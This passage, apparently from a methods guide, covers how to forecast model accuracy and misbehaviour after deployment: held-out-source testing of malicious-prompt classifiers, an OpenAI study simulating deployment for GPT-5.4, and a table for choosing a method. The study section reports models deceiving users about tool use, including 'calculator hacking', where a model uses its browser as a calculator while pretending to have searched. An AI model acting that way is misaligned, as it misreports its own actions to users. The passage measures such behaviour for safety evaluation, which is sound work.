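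One likely reason for the drop is that many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well just by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 97% accuracy. But accuracy also fell on a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, from 94.5% on its usual test set to 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training. On another mixed dataset, it fell by only 1.2 points.

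The variation across datasets matters as much to a forecast as the average does. With Llama, accuracy on the 17 held-out datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18) averaged 81% but ranged from 43% to nearly 100%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the next source of prompts differs from these datasets as much as they differ from each other, a forecast of 81% could easily be off by 20 points.

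Fomin warns that datasets built by similar methods will make the drop in performance look too small. For the same reason, if five hospitals use the same scanner, holding one out reveals little about performance at a sixth that uses a different scanner. At least one hospital should stay out of both training and model selection to provide the final estimate.

### A laboratory's forecasts checked after release

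Few developers publish forecasts alongside what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had a new model write its own. An AI grader then counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The team used these rates as forecasts of the new model's behaviour in real use. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its rates in real use, but analysed three earlier models in retrospect.

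The forecasts correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, were right in 7 of those 13 cases.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because it pools types of misbehaviour that range from about one to more than 100 cases per 100,000 answers. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but nobody knows in advance which ones will change that much.

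The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The test rates still differed from the real ones, so the largest errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For a hospital, this suggests testing the classifier with the same scanner settings and image software it will use in practice.

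Outsiders can't use private conversations, so the team also tried the public WildChat collection. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Rare failures are hard to forecast with either dataset. If 100,000 conversations contain no such failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000. OpenAI reports that it has used such simulations to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform decisions about deployment.

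### Held-out data alone

A developer who has only ID data can provisionally rank models by their ID error, treating near-ties as ties. The model with the lower ID error is more likely to do better on new data, but the ranking can fail or even reverse if the models rely on spurious features.

Held-out data give no basis for stating a level of deployment error, because the loss of accuracy varied widely across the ten tasks with 172 dataset pairs. A confidence interval around the ID accuracy doesn't help, because it covers only the sampling error on more data from the same source. A model that is well calibrated on ID data may also be poorly calibrated on other data.

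An honest report would give the model's accuracy, name the hospitals, scanners and years that the held-out slides came from, and state that nobody has measured accuracy elsewhere. It could add that testing the model on 100 randomly chosen, labelled slides from a new hospital would estimate its accuracy there to within about 10 percentage points.

### Choosing a method

| Data available | Method | Main assumption | Warning sign |
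|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled deployment data for earlier models | Fit a probit line and forecast with an interval | The new model follows the same line | Recent models fall outside their intervals, or the new model has different pretraining data |
| A few labels for the new model | Measure accuracy directly, and combine it with the line if the two are compatible | The labelled examples are a random sample | The two estimates differ by more than about two standard errors |
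| Unlabelled deployment data and at least three neural networks | Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Agreements don't fit a line closely, or the networks are near-copies |
| Unlabelled deployment data and one model | ATC or ALSA | Confidence or logits relate to accuracy as they did on ID data | New subgroups, a suspected shortcut, or forecasts that disagree |
| Labelled data from several sources | Hold out each source in turn | The new source differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other | Scores vary widely between held-out sources |
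| Recent inputs from an earlier deployment | Run the new model on them and grade its answers | Users and software stay similar | The test doesn't reproduce the current model's known error rate |
| Held-out ID data only | Provisional ranking | Higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy | ID scores are nearly equal, or training and test data overlap |
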